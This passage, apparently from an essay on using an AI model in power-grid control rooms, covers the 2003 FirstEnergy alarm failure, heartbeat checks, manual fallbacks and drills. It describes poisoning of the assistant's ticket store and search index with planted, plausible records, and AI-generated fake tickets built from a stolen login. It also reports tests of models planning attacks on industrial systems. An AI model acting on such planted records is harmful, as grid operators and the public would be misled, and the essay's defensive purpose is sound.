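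Software that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036 because the planted facts sounded plausible. Using source records worked best in the test. Memorywire's developers also designed the test, so an independent comparison would be useful. The example assistant starts each job with an empty memory, so its main risk comes from the ticket store and the search index.

### The alarms that stopped on August 14, 2003

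Staff can't respond to a failure they don't know about. On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in the area of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose EMS had stopped issuing alarms because of a software fault, not an attack. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* and NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* give this sequence:

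| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | The first major line trips, at 44% of its rating |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms remain frozen |
| 15:32 | The second line trips |
| 15:41 | The third line trips |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms aren't working |
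| 16:05 | A fourth line trips, and the failures spread too fast to stop easily |

The first three lines touched trees that had grown too tall. FirstEnergy's measurements were still arriving, and its operators could still send commands. If they had known about the alarm failure, they could have checked the displays by hand, though this would have meant going through many separate screens. Instead they assumed that no alarms meant no problems. When the neighbouring utility AEP said that a line had tripped and reconnected, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report without finding out why it differed from FirstEnergy's own data.

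There were other clues. Some of the control room's paper charts kept scrolling but drew flat lines. The investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. Operators' screens at times took up to 59 seconds to refresh, instead of the normal one to three. The computer staff received automatic messages when the servers failed but didn't tell the operators. After the restart at 15:08, diagnostics showed every expected process running, so the staff thought they had fixed the problem. They didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

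The backup didn't help because the alarm program was still stalled when it moved there. A backup language model can fail in the same way if it reads the same planted ticket. The computer staff and operators eventually discussed a more complete restart but decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and the operators would have lost more of the EMS while it restarted.

If the failure at 14:14 had been visible, the operators would have had 51 minutes to arrange another way of watching the grid before the first line tripped. They might also have taken the phone calls more seriously. NERC lists the lack of any system for detecting an alarm failure among the causes of the blackout, along with the trees and the lack of effective studies of possible failures. Better alarm software therefore wouldn't have addressed every cause.

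An AI assistant could make this kind of failure even harder to notice. If one had been summarising FirstEnergy's alarms at 15:10, it would have received no new alarms and might have reported no problems.

### A heartbeat and a stale-data warning

A heartbeat is a regular signal that a system is working. FirstEnergy's diagnostics at 15:08 checked only that programs were running. A heartbeat for the example assistant should test the whole path from the original alarm to the screen.

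Every 30 seconds, the control room's alarm software could issue a labelled test alarm containing a random number. The test alarm reaches the assistant the same way real alarms do, and the assistant has 20 seconds to repeat the number. Separate software checks the reply and sends the screen a confirmation if it is correct. If two checks in a row fail, or the screen stops receiving messages from the checking software, the screen covers the assistant's panel with a warning and sounds a tone. The warning shouldn't depend on a message that the assistant is down, because a broken network link could block that message too.

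If checks start every T seconds, each check has a time limit of L seconds, and the warning requires k failures in a row, the warning comes at most kT + L seconds after the assistant stops. Here that is 2 × 30 + 20, or 80 seconds. If one check in 1,000 fails by chance, warning after every failure would produce about three false warnings a day, while requiring two failures in a row would produce about one a year if failures were independent. Failures will cluster during storms, so the real number will be higher.

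The assistant also needs a stale-data warning for each source. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should print the time of the newest alarm, ticket and measurement beside every answer, because the model could get these times wrong. When data from a source is too old, the software should hide the last summary, since an operator may otherwise think it is current.

Choosing how long to wait without an alarm before issuing a warning is difficult because a quiet period may be genuine. NERC says FirstEnergy would normally have expected scores of routine alarms in the 90 minutes or so before its operators became suspicious. If that meant 60 alarms at random times, the chance of none in a given 15-minute period would be e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Real alarms come in bursts, so a grid operator should base the time limit on its own alarm records. A warning after 15 minutes would still have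 come well before the first line tripped.

A frozen measurement can still have a fresh time stamp, so the software should also flag a line flow that hasn't changed at all for several minutes. Mylonas and colleagues' system checks for gaps by comparing the number of readings received with the number expected. If fewer than half have arrived, it replaces the answer with a warning, though live alarms probably need a higher threshold. The system never treats a missing reading as zero, and if a study fails, it reports the result as unavailable instead of reporting no violations.

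The heartbeat tests whether the assistant is working, not whether it is honest. Planted text that hides one crew's warning would pass every check.

### What has to work without the assistant

Some functions must never depend on the assistant:

- protection relays and automatic frequency control
- SCADA measurements, commands and the original alarm list
- the state estimate and studies of possible failures
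- work permits that protect crews
- telephone contact with crews, power plants and neighbouring operators

Relays and frequency control act too quickly for a person to replace them. In the 2006 European blackout, the first line disconnected two seconds after the switching step. For slower tasks, operators must be able to notice a failure, decide what to do and take over before the failure could do harm. For example, an alarm summary might be missing for five minutes before anyone was at risk. If the heartbeat took 80 seconds to detect the failure, operators would have 3 minutes and 40 seconds to return to the original alarms.

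| The assistant's job | Time to take over (illustrative) | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise live alarms | 3 minutes | A second operator reads the original list |
| Find an emergency procedure | 2 minutes | Paper copies or files on a local computer |
| Draft tomorrow's switching | 4 hours | Engineers read the tickets and postpone work that can wait |
| Draft next month's outages | 3 days | Engineers do the work in the usual planning software |

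The fallback must not depend on the assistant's login, search index or network connection, or one fault could disable both. The action gate must also keep running when the assistant is withdrawn, because engineers under pressure can write dangerous switching requests too.

### Drills

Operators need regular practice to meet those times. Engineers could prepare outages entirely by hand on one quiet working day a month, which would mean going without the assistant on about 5% of working days. Emergencies are better practiced in the training simulator, where a slow response can't hurt anyone.

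Drills should include silent failures. The trainer could freeze the assistant's summary while its clock keeps running, and measure how long the team takes to notice. In another drill, the assistant could show a false line status while SCADA shows the right one. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors and voltage readings. The computer staff should take part too, since in 2003 they had information the operators needed.

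If the drill's limit is four hours, a team that withdraws the assistant in two minutes but takes nine hours to prepare the next day's outages has failed. The operator can then add staff, simplify the manual procedure or plan fewer outages. New employees need special attention because they may never have done the job without the assistant.

### Resilience and its price

Security researcher Saman Zonouz said in Georgia Tech's September 2026 article that "the right frame is resilience", meaning a grid that keeps operating safely when its AI fails or an attacker compromises it, rather than an AI system that never fails. Zonouz helped plan the October 26 and 27 workshop described in the National Academies' *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System*. The workshop's draft agenda included a session on critical roles for humans and a discussion of whether autonomous, agentic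 grid operations are realistic. The National Academies also made reliability and safety in systems with AI part of the workshop's task.

The argument is convincing for availability, because a supplier's mistake or a cut cable can stop even an assistant that resists every attack. It is weaker for confidentiality, because even a good fallback can't recover stolen data.

The main cost of being able to work without the assistant is employing enough analysts. CAISO's outage reviews reportedly took about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages. Five analysts working eight-hour days could do that by hand. If a similar operator reduced the team to two after introducing an assistant, it would fall behind by 24 hours of work each day the assistant was unavailable. It could postpone most outages, but only for as long as the maintenance could wait.

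Some of the assistant's work may have no manual equivalent. For example, no team can run 1,000 outage studies by hand in half an hour. Operators can instead run the grid more cautiously, with fewer lines out of service and more spare capacity, which usually means paying for more expensive generation.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI to gradually replace human workers in critical infrastructure, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. They argue that protections will be much more expensive to add later, and compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. The comparison seems fair for staffing, since a utility can keep an experienced analyst by paying a salary, but training a replacement after the whole team has left could take years.

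### Faster attackers

AI-assisted attacks increased in autumn 2026, and the models available to attackers are getting better at planning them. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests by the security company Frenos, which had ten models try to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American one in 5.2%. The models received information about their targets and only wrote plans, so these figures don't show how often a real attack would work. The tests also didn't measure prompt injection against a grid assistant.

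They still matter for the example assistant because planning takes patience. A contractor's stolen login might give an attacker access to years of tickets, and an AI model could study their style and write hundreds of convincing fake tickets overnight. If the security team doesn't read its alerts until the next morning, the assistant could already have used the fake tickets. Software should therefore hold drafts and cut outgoing connections at any hour, without waiting for a person.

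Someone still has to decide what to do next, and staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five people once holidays and illness are included. Sabin notes that many operators lack the staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their systems can disrupt service. The White House, AI companies and cybersecurity organisations have started programmes to help with the costs. Small utilities could share an on-call team, provided its members know whom to phone in each control room. A utility that can't arrange night cover can close the assistant's outgoing connections overnight and let it prepare drafts for the morning shift.
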